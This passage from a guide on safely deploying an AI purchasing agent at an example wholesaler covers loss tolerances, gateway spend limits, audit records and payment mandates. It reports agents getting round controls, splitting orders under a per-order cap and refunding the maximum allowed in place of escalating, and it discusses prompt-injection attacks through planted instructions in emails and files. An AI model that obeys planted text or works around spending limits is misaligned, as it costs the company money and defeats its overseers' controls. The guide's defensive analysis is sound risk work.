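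| Unnoticed contract term | An $800 order includes a promise to buy every month for a year | Months | Only if the supplier agrees |
| Chilled load sent to the wrong depot | Spoiled food, or illness if customers eat it | Hours with a temperature sensor, otherwise a day or more | None |

The last column needs care because people often call an action reversible when they mean only that it has a cancel button. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes.

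- **No effect:** the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- **Restorable:** the company can put everything back exactly as it was.
- **Compensable:** a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent, at a limited and predictable cost.
- **Hard to recover:** recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort.
- **Irreversible:** nothing can recall the action or make up for it.

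A purchase order is never restorable, because exact restoration requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, and the supplier has seen the order. But an order with a fixed cancellation fee is compensable. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible when the cost of compensating for it is prohibitive. It points out that a company can work out how reversible a task is before the agent starts it.

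Some orders, however, can be reversed only for a limited time. Suppose the napkin supplier accepts free cancellations until 5 p.m. on the day of the order. The wholesaler would notice a duplicate only on delivery, three days later, which is too late to cancel unless something detects the duplicate before the deadline. The wholesaler should therefore compare how long each failure takes to detect with how long it has to cancel.

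Undoing a mistake can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring an earlier copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased changes someone else had made since. The wholesaler could cause the same problem by cancelling a duplicate order after a clerk had added gloves to it. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command is not enough reason to let an agent act on its own, and that rating an action's reversibility does not replace rating its severity. It can also be unclear which of their reversibility classes a tool belongs in. When Sufi reviewed the draft ratings of 148 software tools with an AI's help, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to reverse.

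IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recorded $3 billion in losses from business email compromise in 2025. In this fraud, criminals take over or imitate a company's email account, often to redirect payments. The FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases of financial fraud that year and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted theft, or 58%, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site. The wholesaler should expect to recover a smaller share if it learns of the theft only when the real supplier complains a month later, because the criminal will probably have moved the money by then.

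### Two tolerances for lost money

A list of failures does not settle how much loss is acceptable. The wholesaler's finance director sets two limits:

- **Average loss:** serious errors may cost at most $500 a week on average.
- **Single-fault loss:** any one fault may cost at most $60,000.

Both figures are net, which means after cancellations and returns.

The average limit of $500 a week gives a target for the error rate. Suppose a serious error costs $1,000 net. At 500 orders a week, one serious error in 1,000 orders means half an error a week, for an average loss of $500. If a serious error typically cost $2,000, the agent could make only one such error in 2,000 orders. The limit is about 0.125% of the $400,000 the wholesaler spends through the agent each week.

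A limit on average loss alone would permit a disaster if it were rare enough. A fault that cost $500,000 once in 1,000 weeks, or about every 19 years, would average exactly $500 a week, but it could also bankrupt the company in the first month. Pan and colleagues observe that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and an average is a poor summary of losses with that pattern. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) similarly points out that a test score of 75% does not show whether the other 25% of cases are recoverable or catastrophic.

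The single-fault limit on its own would let the agent lose $50,000 every week, or $2.6 million a year.

The two limits also interact, because a single $60,000 fault uses up 120 weeks of the $500 weekly allowance. One serious error in 1,000 orders is the most that the average limit can allow, and only if there are no large faults. If the wholesaler expects even one large fault every few years, its everyday error rate has to be lower.

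"One fault" here means one cause, however many orders it affects, so the 48 forgotten napkin orders would count as one fault of $38,400, not 48 small errors. A fault shared by several agents also counts as one. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the wholesaler runs separate agents for food and equipment on one model, it should add up the losses that a shared mistake could cause through both.

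The finance director chose $60,000 because the company could pay it from cash and still meet its wages. Another company would choose a different limit, but it should be able to give a similar reason. At the agent's normal pace of $80,000 over an eight-hour day, losses from a fault that made every order worthless would reach the limit in six hours. A loop that placed orders faster would reach it sooner, so the next task is to put a spend ceiling on the agent.

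### Losses that money does not capture

Suppose the wholesaler also supplies a hospital kitchen with thickener for the drinks of patients who cannot safely swallow thin liquids. If the agent misses a $200 order, the wholesaler loses perhaps $40 of profit, which is well within both limits, but the patients could choke.

For missed hospital orders, it is better to set a separate limit on stock than to put a price on the harm: the wholesaler's stock of thickener must never fall below a week of the hospital's normal use. Staff can check that every day without agreeing on what a patient's safety is worth. The wholesaler could instead price each missed order at, say, $50,000 and count that towards the average. This would acknowledge that no supplier can promise zero failures, but it would let the wholesaler offset a risk to patients against savings on napkins, and the patients get none of the savings.

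For some products, it may be best not to use the agent at all. Doshi and colleagues accept that high-stakes settings may warrant giving agents very little autonomy, or none. If the hospital's products make up only a few of the wholesaler's 500 weekly orders, the wholesaler could leave them to a human buyer or to its old reorder-point software and lose little of the agent's benefit.

### Who should set the tolerance

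Leveson and Thomas name management, government regulation and customers as possible sources for the list of losses. The same three sources can supply the tolerances. The finance director can decide how much of the company's money to risk. The hospital's catering manager should help set the minimum stock of thickener, because the wholesaler cannot judge how long the hospital could manage without it. Food safety law sets the limits for chilled goods, which the wholesaler may tighten but not relax.

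The company that sells the agent should not set the tolerance, because it would bear little of the loss. Foley & Lardner warn that standard contracts for AI software usually cap the seller's liability at the fees paid, often a year's subscription, and exclude indirect losses such as excess stock and lost production. If the wholesaler pays $20,000 a year, it would bear at least $40,000 of a $60,000 loss, even if the seller accepted all the blame.

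The staff who built or installed the agent know best how it fails, so they should help write the list. But they want it to go live, so somebody else should sign the limits before the test results arrive. If the results show one serious error in 600 orders, costing about $830 a week, a team that has spent a year on the project will be tempted to argue that $830 was acceptable all along.

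## Limiting what a single failure can cost

The example wholesaler needs limits that keep the loss from any single fault within the finance director's $60,000 tolerance, even when the agent has misread an email, forgotten an order or been tricked by a criminal.

### Why the limits belong in the gateway

The easiest way to limit an agent is to add a line to its instructions, such as "never spend more than $2,000 on one order". A language model will usually follow that line, but everything else it reads also affects its output, so a supplier's email saying that the limit has gone up could lead it to overspend. It can also get the arithmetic wrong.

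*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a gateway makes. Simulated customer-service agents had to offer a customer two cheaper remedies before paying a refund, and all of them were told to look up this policy. Without a gateway, the agents paid the refund too early in 9 of 30 runs. With a gateway that checked the sequence of steps, they never did so in 30 runs. The number of runs completed correctly also rose from 20 to 27, partly because six of the eight agents that the gateway stopped went back and did the steps they had skipped. The researchers work for Skilder, which makes a product of this kind, but the plain gateway did slightly better than Skilder's own system, which completed 24 runs correctly.

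Some of the six models in that study were small, and the best current models would probably break the policy less often. But the finance director would still have no upper limit on the loss, because nothing would stop the remaining violations.

The agent's credentials should only let it read the records it needs and submit proposals to the gateway. It should have no supplier passwords, card numbers or bank logins, so that it cannot bypass the gateway. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested a strict version of this approach, using a small operating-system kernel called seL4 to confine an agent to the functions its task required. The tests came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks in which some of the text contains planted instructions. The model, fooled by these instructions, attempted 2,095 calls to functions it was not allowed to use, and the kernel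 refused all of them.

Narrow credentials cannot stop the agent from misusing a function it needs, so an agent that can order napkins can still order too many. People also undo this control by accident, for instance by leaving a supplier's password in a shared document the agent can read.

### The wholesaler's limits and how they fail

| Limit | Setting at the example wholesaler | Failure it bounds |
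|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers and items | 120 suppliers, each with its own product list | Orders from unknown sellers or for unwanted products |
| Price limit | At most 5% above the agreed price | Overcharging |
| Order cap | $2,000 | Pallets instead of cases |
| Supplier cap | Three times the supplier's usual week, about $10,000 on average | Fraud by, or in the name of, one supplier |
| Stock cap | Four weeks' sales, counting goods on order | Repeated or oversized orders for one product |
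| Spend ceiling | $120,000 in any 24 hours | All bad orders together |
| Rate limit | 30 orders in any hour | A loop |
| Request number | One for each proposed order | A second copy of the same order |
| Hold | Two hours before an order goes to the supplier | Mistakes that a later check can catch |
| Automatic cut-off | Ten refusals in an hour | A fault that would otherwise run all day |

An approved list does not protect against a criminal who is on it. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, planted instructions succeeded against undefended agents about 45% of the time. With the checks, none of the attacks AgentDojo counts got a harmful action through, but some planted instructions still diverted payments to payees the user already knew. A criminal who takes over the email account of one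 of the wholesaler's 120 suppliers could exploit the same weakness. The supplier cap limits how much the criminal can take, provided the agent cannot edit the supplier's bank details.

Strict lists also block good orders. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that, in a small test on the same banking tasks, a gateway with an approved-payee list cut the share of tasks completed from 100% to 80% because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The wholesaler can send such cases to a person.

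An agent can easily get around the order cap by splitting an order. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three purchases of $90 each are within the first limit but total $270, and software that checks each purchase separately cannot detect that they exceed the daily limit. The paper reports no measurements, but the arithmetic is enough to show the problem.

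Human buyers split orders to avoid needing a manager's approval. An agent might do it to finish its task. If the gateway refuses a $5,000 order for glassware, the agent can place three smaller orders for the same glasses. In a related case from another of Stettler and colleagues' tests, a customer demanded a $1,200 refund when the gateway allowed at most $500 at a time. The agent should have passed the request to a person. No refund above $500 went through, but in 9 of 60 runs the agent refunded exactly $500, an amount nobody had requested.

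To catch split orders, the gateway should total orders by supplier, by product and overall. Kurady and colleagues warn that aliases and multiple accounts make such totals unreliable, so the gateway should identify a supplier by its tax number or bank account rather than its name. Changes made after the check can also get around a limit. In their insurance example, software approves an account with $210,000 of past losses, under a limit of $250,000, and a later document adds $75,000 of losses without another check. An ordering agent could similarly place an $800 order for napkins and then email the supplier to change 40 cases to 400. The gateway has to treat every amendment as a new order and check the new total.

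**Request numbers** prevent duplicate orders. If the connection drops and the agent resends an order with the same number, the gateway returns the first result instead of ordering twice. Ordinary software should attach the number, because a model might generate a new one for each attempt. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a stricter form for a procurement agent, in which each authorisation covers one exact transaction and expires once the agent has used it.

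A request number does not stop an agent that has lost track of its first order from ordering napkins again, because the new order gets a new number. The stock cap of four weeks' sales, or 200 cases, limits these repeat orders. A gateway that counted both the cases on the shelf and those on their way would let through only four of the agent's 48 napkin orders.

Price needs its own limit because a slow overcharge leaves every total looking normal. If suppliers charged 10% too much on everything, the wholesaler would lose $8,000 a day and pass $60,000 on the eighth day. A 5% limit would still allow a loss of $4,000 a day, so somebody still has to compare invoices with the agreed prices.

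The rate limit mainly gives more time to catch a fault. At 30 orders an hour, a loop that could otherwise place a hundred orders within minutes would need at least three hours. The limit does not stop a fault that produces a few large orders or one bad order a day.

A hold makes mistakes easier to undo, because the wholesaler can withdraw an order that the supplier has not yet seen. It also gives software time to compare a whole batch with a normal day's orders. If neither a person nor software checks the batch, the hold only delays it. Some orders cannot wait two hours, such as an order for cream just before a dairy's daily deadline. For shipments, even a ten-minute hold could leave enough time to check a second tracking source before the agent pays for air freight based on late data.

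The automatic cut-off stops all ordering when something looks wrong. Repeated refusals are a good trigger because an agent that is working properly should rarely be refused. If the trigger is too sensitive, though, it will prevent overspending but leave the wholesaler short of stock. Staff also need a shutdown procedure that specifies who may restart the agent.

### Keeping the running total right

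The spend ceiling has to cover any 24-hour period, not a calendar day. If it reset at midnight, a faulty agent could commit $120,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $120,000 at 12:05 a.m. Under a rolling ceiling, the gateway checks each new order against the total committed in the previous 24 hours and refuses any order that would take that total over $120,000.

Several agents, or several copies of one agent, can also overshoot a ceiling by checking it at the same moment. Say the wholesaler has committed $119,000 of a $120,000 ceiling. If ten copies each find $1,000 left and each place an $800 order, the total becomes $127,000. Khan (2026) tested this in *Token Budgets* with agents that shared a budget for AI usage fees. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when they could read and update the spending counter at the same time, and in none when software locked the counter so that only one agent could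 use it at a time. Khan also collected 63 reports of agents overrunning their budgets in practice. All concern the bills for running AI models rather than purchases of goods, but the counting problem is identical.

The gateway should set the money aside before it sends an order and correct the amount afterwards. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes this approach for computing resources. If the software cannot tell whether an action took place, it counts the maximum as used. Similarly, if a supplier's website freezes halfway through an $800 order, the wholesaler's gateway should keep counting the $800 as spent until someone confirms that no order exists.

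### The worst-case loss

With an accurate ceiling, the wholesaler can work out the most that a runaway agent could cost it:

**Worst-case loss = daily spend ceiling × days until stopped × share not recovered**

The ceiling of $120,000 is 50% above the average day's $80,000, which leaves room for busy days. Suppose the wholesaler stops a fault within a day and, after cancellations and returns, loses 40% of what the agent committed. The worst case is $120,000 × 1 × 0.4 = $48,000, which is within the $60,000 tolerance. If stopping the fault takes two days, the worst case is $96,000, which exceeds the tolerance.

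The wholesaler would now notice a duplicate napkin order only on delivery, after three days, so the formula gives a loss of $144,000. The wholesaler has to change something, and each option has a drawback.

| Choice | Worst-case loss | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop faults within one day | $120,000 × 1 × 0.4 = $48,000 | Someone or something must check the orders every day |
| Allow two days, with a lower ceiling | $75,000 × 2 × 0.4 = $60,000 | The ceiling is below an average day's orders |
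| Allow two days, but recover more | $120,000 × 2 × 0.25 = $60,000 | Suppliers must agree to better cancellation terms |
| Allow two days and accept the risk | $120,000 × 2 × 0.4 = $96,000 | The finance director must find another $36,000 |

A daily check looks like the best of these options. It would take some staff time, while a $75,000 ceiling would block good orders on most days.

Part of a day must count as a full day, because a rolling 24-hour ceiling of $120,000 lets an agent commit the full amount at once and again exactly 24 hours later. A fault that lasts 25 hours therefore counts as two days, and one that starts at 5 p.m. on Friday and goes unnoticed until 9 a.m. on Monday counts as three. The simplest way to limit losses from overnight and weekend faults is for the gateway to refuse orders outside working hours.

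The share not recovered is the least reliable number in the formula, because the 40% is an average across products and a fault may mostly affect those with higher losses. Suppose the wholesaler loses everything it spends on unwanted fresh food and 28% of what it spends on the rest. If $20,000 of the $120,000 goes on fresh food, the loss is $20,000 plus $28,000, which is the $48,000 above. If half of the ceiling goes on fresh food, the loss is $76,800. The calculation therefore holds only if fresh food has its own ceiling of $20,000 a day.

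Mistaken orders become harder to reverse with time. If the wholesaler catches one before the supplier's 5 p.m. cancellation deadline, it can cancel at no cost. By the next morning the goods may already be on a lorry, so a fault that runs for twice as long can cost more than twice as much.

### Losses that a spend ceiling does not limit

The wholesaler can keep its old reorder-point software running as a backup in case the agent fails to place an order. The agent is supposed to reorder napkins when 50 cases remain. If the total on the shelf and on order falls to 40, the old program orders another 40. At ten sales a day and three days for delivery, ten cases will be left when the new order arrives. The same program can protect the hospital's week's supply of thickener, with a trigger set high enough to cover the delivery time.

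A ceiling can cause shortages. If a runaway agent has committed $120,000 by mid-morning, the gateway will refuse orders for cream and thickener for the rest of the day. The backup program therefore needs a separate allowance, say $10,000 a day, that the agent cannot spend. A single fault, such as a wrong stock count, could cause both the agent and the program to place bad orders, so the formula should include the allowance: $130,000 × 1 × 0.4 = $52,000.

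Spoiled goods also need a separate limit. Diverting a lorry might cost $300 and ruin $15,000 of cream and cheese, so the gateway should limit the value of the cargo as well as the price of the transport. Since $52,000 of the tolerance is already in use, the agent may divert chilled goods worth at most the remaining $8,000 in any 24 hours, and a person decides about the rest. This limit protects the wholesaler's money but not its customers' health, so the gateway can also enforce the earlier rule about working cold stores, using a sensor reading from the depot.

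Long contracts can exceed the ceiling because the gateway may check only the first payment. An $800 monthly order with a one-year commitment binds the wholesaler to spend $9,600. The gateway should accept orders only on the wholesaler's standard terms, with no free text, and count the total value of any commitment towards the ceiling. The agent's emails are harder to control, since a supplier could take a friendly reply as acceptance. Fixed templates help, as does a mandate (a signed record of what a person has authorised the agent to buy) if suppliers check it.

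If the agent also sets selling prices, as it did in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, it needs a minimum price too.

### What happened when trading software had no working limit

Securities firms have let software place orders for decades, long enough for regulators to see how limits fail. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital was handling 212 small customer orders when its order-routing software began sending millions of orders to the market. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the software made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

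Knight had set limits on how much capital it would risk, but the SEC found that its controls could not stop orders that took the firm as a whole over those limits. Knight also did not compare the orders leaving its router with the orders coming in, a check that would have exposed the fault almost immediately. Before the market opened, automatic emails had mentioned an error in the router, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

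The wholesaler can easily add the missing comparison between the orders suppliers confirm and the orders the gateway approved. The cut-off should trip if suppliers confirm orders that the gateway never approved, or more orders than it approved.

Knight broke an existing rule, Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders above pre-set credit or capital thresholds (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, 2010). The firm paid $12 million to settle the SEC's case. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, adds that brokers should have controls that halt a malfunctioning system.

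The EU's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, are more specific. Firms must set price limits, maximum order values and volumes, and limits on the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. The wholesaler's cut-off should likewise withdraw orders still on hold as well as refuse new ones.

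FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, lists mistakes that brokers still commonly make with limits. Firms set thresholds that do not suit their business, cannot show why they chose them, raise them temporarily without making sure that they come back down, and rely on separate systems without checking the total across them. A wholesaler is most likely to forget to reverse a temporary increase. If it raised the ceiling to $200,000 for Christmas and forgot to lower it, the worst case for the agent alone would be $80,000. The software should make every increase expire on a fixed date.

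The comparison with trading is imperfect. Knight could sell its unwanted shares and lost about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions that the fault left it with, whereas the wholesaler expects to lose 40% on unwanted goods. But the wholesaler has hours to react, rather than the minutes Knight had.

### Designs that restrict what untrusted text can do

Caps limit the damage from a bad order. Researchers have also tried to prevent bad orders caused by text that the agent reads.

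**CaMeL**, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, splits the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second reads untrusted text such as emails, but it has no tools and can only fill in values the plan needs. Ordinary software runs the plan, labels each value with its origin and checks the labels before every tool call.

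At the wholesaler, the plan might be to read the napkin supplier's current price and then order 40 cases. A malicious email could give a false price, but it could not add a payment to a stranger. A rule could also block any order whose delivery address came from an email.

Agents with this security complete fewer tasks and need more processing. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With its rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed 37.5% of the ordinary tasks. With the rules off, it completed 67% with one model and 71% with the other. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also needed nearly three times as much text processing as an undefended agent on a typical task. An ordering agent would probably be affected more than most, because so much of its work is reacting to what suppliers write.

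*The LLMbda Calculus* presents its own looser design, which completed 65% to 75% of the tasks and let through 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels cannot solve this, because the user did want the agent to follow the file. A wholesaler that tells its agent to accept suppliers' price lists runs the same risk, so it would need the price limit and the caps even with CaMeL installed.

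CaMeL checks one tool call at a time. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole plan before any of it runs, so it could enforce a rule such as "never cancel a carrier until another has accepted". The extension will sometimes reject a safe plan because it approximates what happens inside loops.

**Progent** (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is less restrictive. A language model writes a list of permitted tool calls for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old list with the new one. A revision that only removes permissions takes effect at once, while one that adds any needs approval. For example, after reading the stock records, the model might limit the agent to ordering 40 cases from the usual supplier. If an email then led the model to add a new supplier, someone would have to approve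 the change.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. The researchers got this result even though they approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions added permissions, so the reviewer's workload should be manageable. But Progent, like the gateway, will still let through a foolish order if its rules permit it.

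Those attack rates are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. *aiAuthZ* found that two 2026 models, with no defence added, resisted one of AgentDojo's standard attacks in all 20 trials. Progent would therefore have fewer successful attacks to prevent today, at least among those that model developers already know about, but a criminal who had studied the wholesaler's agent would try something else.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent proposes actions but has no credentials to execute them. Software turns each proposal into a structured request that states the target, the conditions that must hold and how to undo the action. The software attaches a fingerprint of the evidence and scores the possible consequences, including how far they would spread and how hard they would be to reverse. Low-scoring requests need only a rule check. Higher-scoring ones need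 votes from automated reviewers, and the highest-scoring also need human review. An approved request gets a signed certificate that soon expires. A separate program, called a broker, checks the certificate and rechecks the current situation just before acting. For example, if a lorry was to be diverted around a closed road and the road reopened after the request was approved, the broker would refuse to divert the lorry.

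He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 sample requests, running each five times. The rule check typically took about 2 milliseconds and the automated vote 185, delays no supplier would notice. The system let through unsafe requests at a rate of 0.4%, which would be four times the wholesaler's limit, since it can tolerate serious errors in at most 0.1% of its orders. The rate may be different in purchasing, because the requests concerned cloud computing and the prototype ran on one workstation with simulated targets. Nobody has shown how the design performs in purchasing.

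Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can be enough, because the relevant facts become available at different times. Their example is a care-home robot, but the idea also applies to a chilled lorry. Before anything happens, software can check whether the plan follows company policy. Just before departure, it can check whether the depot's cold store is working. It can't check whether the food is staying cold until the journey is under way. Each of these three layers guarantees its part with some probability, provided that the previous layer's guarantee holds.

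If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the whole action is safe with a probability of at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, even if the failures are related. Three layers that are each 99% reliable guarantee only a 97% chance of a safe action, which allows up to 15 unsafe actions in 500. A failure rate of about one in 3,000 for each layer would be enough to keep unsafe actions to one in 1,000.

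Bensalem and colleagues have not tested this proposal or measured the delay that three checks would add. They say that nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the probabilities, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. A company that replaced the language model would have to estimate them all again.

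## Recording who authorised an order and who is bound by it

The gateway controls which orders leave the wholesaler. Weeks later, somebody may have to explain one of them to the finance director, an auditor, an unpaid supplier or a court. The agent's explanation is unreliable, so other software has to record each order as the agent places it.

### What the record of one order contains

For a routine order of napkins, the invented wholesaler's record might look like this.

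| Question | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Ordering agent 2, with the version of its model and instructions | Login system |
| For whom? | The purchasing manager | Register of who answers for each agent |
| Under what limits? | Approved products and suppliers, $2,000 an order, as set on 1 December | Gateway |
| On what information? | 50 cases in stock, none on order, the supplier's latest price list | Copies saved at the time |
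| What happened? | Gateway approved 40 cases for $800 at 10:14, supplier confirmed at 12:31 | Gateway and supplier |

Saving the information the agent used takes the most work, because stock counts and prices keep changing. By the time somebody asks why the agent bought napkins, the database will show a different count. The software therefore has to save a copy of what the agent read, including any emails. If the copy shows 50 cases when the shelf held 500, the fault was in the data, and that could determine who pays for the order.

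The record should also reveal tampering. One common method is to add to each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes an old entry, the code in the next entry no longer matches. Four years is a sensible minimum for keeping these records, since most US states allow that long to sue over a sale of goods.

Naming the purchasing manager identifies one person who can explain why the agent had those limits and can withdraw them, without blaming the manager for every mistake.

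### How a borrowed login destroys the record

The fastest way to connect an agent to an ordering system is to give it an employee's username and password. Suppose the wholesaler lends its agent the purchasing manager's login, and an order for 1,000 cases of napkins appears. The order is logged under the manager's name, but the manager, the agent or a thief with the password could have placed it. Managers can't use such a log to prove they didn't place an order, and they can blame the agent for their own mistakes. Security engineers say the log lacks non-repudiation, meaning that whoever placed the order can plausibly deny it.

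The login also gives the agent the manager's authority to spend $10,000 on an order, along with any other powers the manager has, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

A login made for software can be just as bad if it is old and powerful. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a hurried team giving a procurement agent an existing software account with broad purchasing powers. Two weeks later, auditors find orders beyond delegated authority, contracts renewed at outdated prices, and changes to supplier bank details that the finance system approved automatically. The investigators have chat traces, fragments of instructions and tool logs, none of which gives a clear account on its own. This hypothetical case involves no unusual failure, only an agent with no named sponsor and a login with far more power than the job required.

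The US standards agency NIST has been working on this problem through 2026. Its August post *Back to the Future* says that lending credentials is a bad idea in all contexts and that people now commonly lend them to agents. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The wholesaler's log would then record both ordering agent 2 and the purchasing manager.

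A separate identity is of little use if its credential is easy to steal. Many companies give agents an API key, a fixed password for software that works for anyone who has a copy. People often leave these keys in configuration files and logs, and anyone who steals one could place orders in the agent's name. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly and cover only the current task, and it points to a standard that makes the sender prove it holds a matching secret. Another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, supports much more detailed permissions. With it, the wholesaler could issue a credential for buying up to 50 cases of napkins from one supplier, valid for an hour.

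Authority also has to narrow as agents pass work along. If the ordering agent asks a freight agent to book a lorry, the freight agent should get permission only to book that lorry. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that would carry such limits from one agent to the next. It also warns that agents can ask users for more information during a task, and that an agent could use this feature to obtain a password and impersonate the user. The wholesaler should tell its staff never to give the agent a password.

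In October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series, which the August post had said would turn next to principles for durable design. These posts are advice, and no company can yet claim to meet a NIST standard for agent identity. The agency's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), was still asking how companies might identify agents and what details an agent's identity must include. According to the project page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the agency has published a summary of the comments on that paper and is still collecting more, ahead of a draft project description. (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page uses where the paper had "AI".)

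Identity shows who acted, but a dispute may depend on what the person wanted. Two industry coalitions told NIST that records should clearly separate what the person intended from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

### How Google's payment protocol works

Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, to give sellers and payment firms evidence of a buyer's permission. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The check fails if even one digit of the signed document changes.

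The main document is the mandate, the signed record of what the agent may buy. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, one mandate covers the goods and a linked one covers the payment. If the purchasing manager wanted napkins and did not intend to watch the purchase, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Request.** The manager tells the agent what to buy. Software turns the request into limits, such as the product, the quantity and the highest price, and the manager signs them. The mandate is still open, because there is no final purchase yet.
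2. **Offer.** The agent chooses the goods. The supplier's system replies with the exact items, price and terms, signed by the supplier.
3. **Signed mandate.** The mandates close around that offer. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, explains that a closed mandate captures the user's or the agent's authorisation for a specific amount.
4. **Merchant's check.** The supplier's software checks the signatures and compares the mandate with the offer it made.
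5. **Payment.** The payment firm checks the payment mandate and releases the money. The protocol provides receipts for both the purchase and the payment.

The mandate for the goods contains the supplier's whole signed offer, so the buyer's signature covers the supplier's signature too. If someone changed 40 cases to 400 after the signing, or the supplier raised the price, the signatures would no longer match. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a shopping standard that uses AP2, describes this mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

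Version 0.2 added support for purchases made with no person present. Google announced it when handing the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, and gave the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. Older articles describe different documents. Those about version 0.1 refer to intent, cart and payment mandates, according to FARIGATE, a product that checks the protocol's mandates.

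Under the August 2026 version of UCP, AP2 mandates apply only if both the business and the buying platform support them. Many of the wholesaler's 120 suppliers probably take orders by email and send an invoice, so the protocol would do little for those orders. But the wholesaler can use the same idea internally if the manager signs a mandate and the gateway blocks any order outside it.

### A valid mandate for the wrong order

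An order can be one that nobody wanted even if every signature on it is genuine. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop has a record of an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

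One cause is standing permission. The shopper may have given the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and that access still works at the checkout, where the shop can't see today's instruction. Luitel's remedy has five parts:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits written for that task
- a shared reference number that every company involved stores
- a check against the limits before each action
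- records that reveal later changes

AP2 supplies some of this, including evidence of the limits the user approved and what each participant saw. Luitel points out that AP2 does not settle who bears a loss or how long each company must keep the evidence.

The other weak point is the translation of instructions into a mandate. Suppose the purchasing manager writes, "Get enough napkins for the holidays, about 100 cases", and the agent drafts a mandate for up to 1,000. The manager is busy and signs it. The agent orders 1,000 cases, and every later check succeeds because the order matches the mandate. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original words with the structured limits so that investigators can compare them. The comparison would expose the mistake afterwards, but preventing the order would require a careful reader or a separate limit.

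Keeping the original words works less well when they are vague. If the manager had written only "enough napkins for the holidays", the record would show no intended quantity to compare with the mandate. The wholesaler can avoid some disputes by requiring a quantity in every request above a certain value.

The gap is widest between companies. Luitel notes that NIST's first project covers agents working inside an organisation and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The wholesaler's agent is an outside source to a napkin supplier. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but would not expressly require evidence linking one company's records to another's.

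### Is the wholesaler bound by an order for 1,000 cases?

Take the same mistake without a mandate. The wholesaler wants 100 cases at $20 each, and its agent sends the supplier an order for 1,000. The bill is $20,000 instead of $2,000, and the 900 extra cases would last 90 selling days. (The gateway would refuse this order, so suppose that the wholesaler went live without one.)

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. It applies when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, which a court can infer from their behaviour. Under UETA, software can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what it did. The drafters' commentary treats the software as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. The order is therefore binding unless the wholesaler can rely on a rule about mistakes.

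Calling software an "agent" can mislead, because software is not a separate legal person who can exceed its authority. A human buyer is an agent in the legal sense, and a company can sometimes escape a deal that the buyer had no authority to make. But the company is usually still bound if the buyer exceeds a spending limit that the supplier didn't know about.

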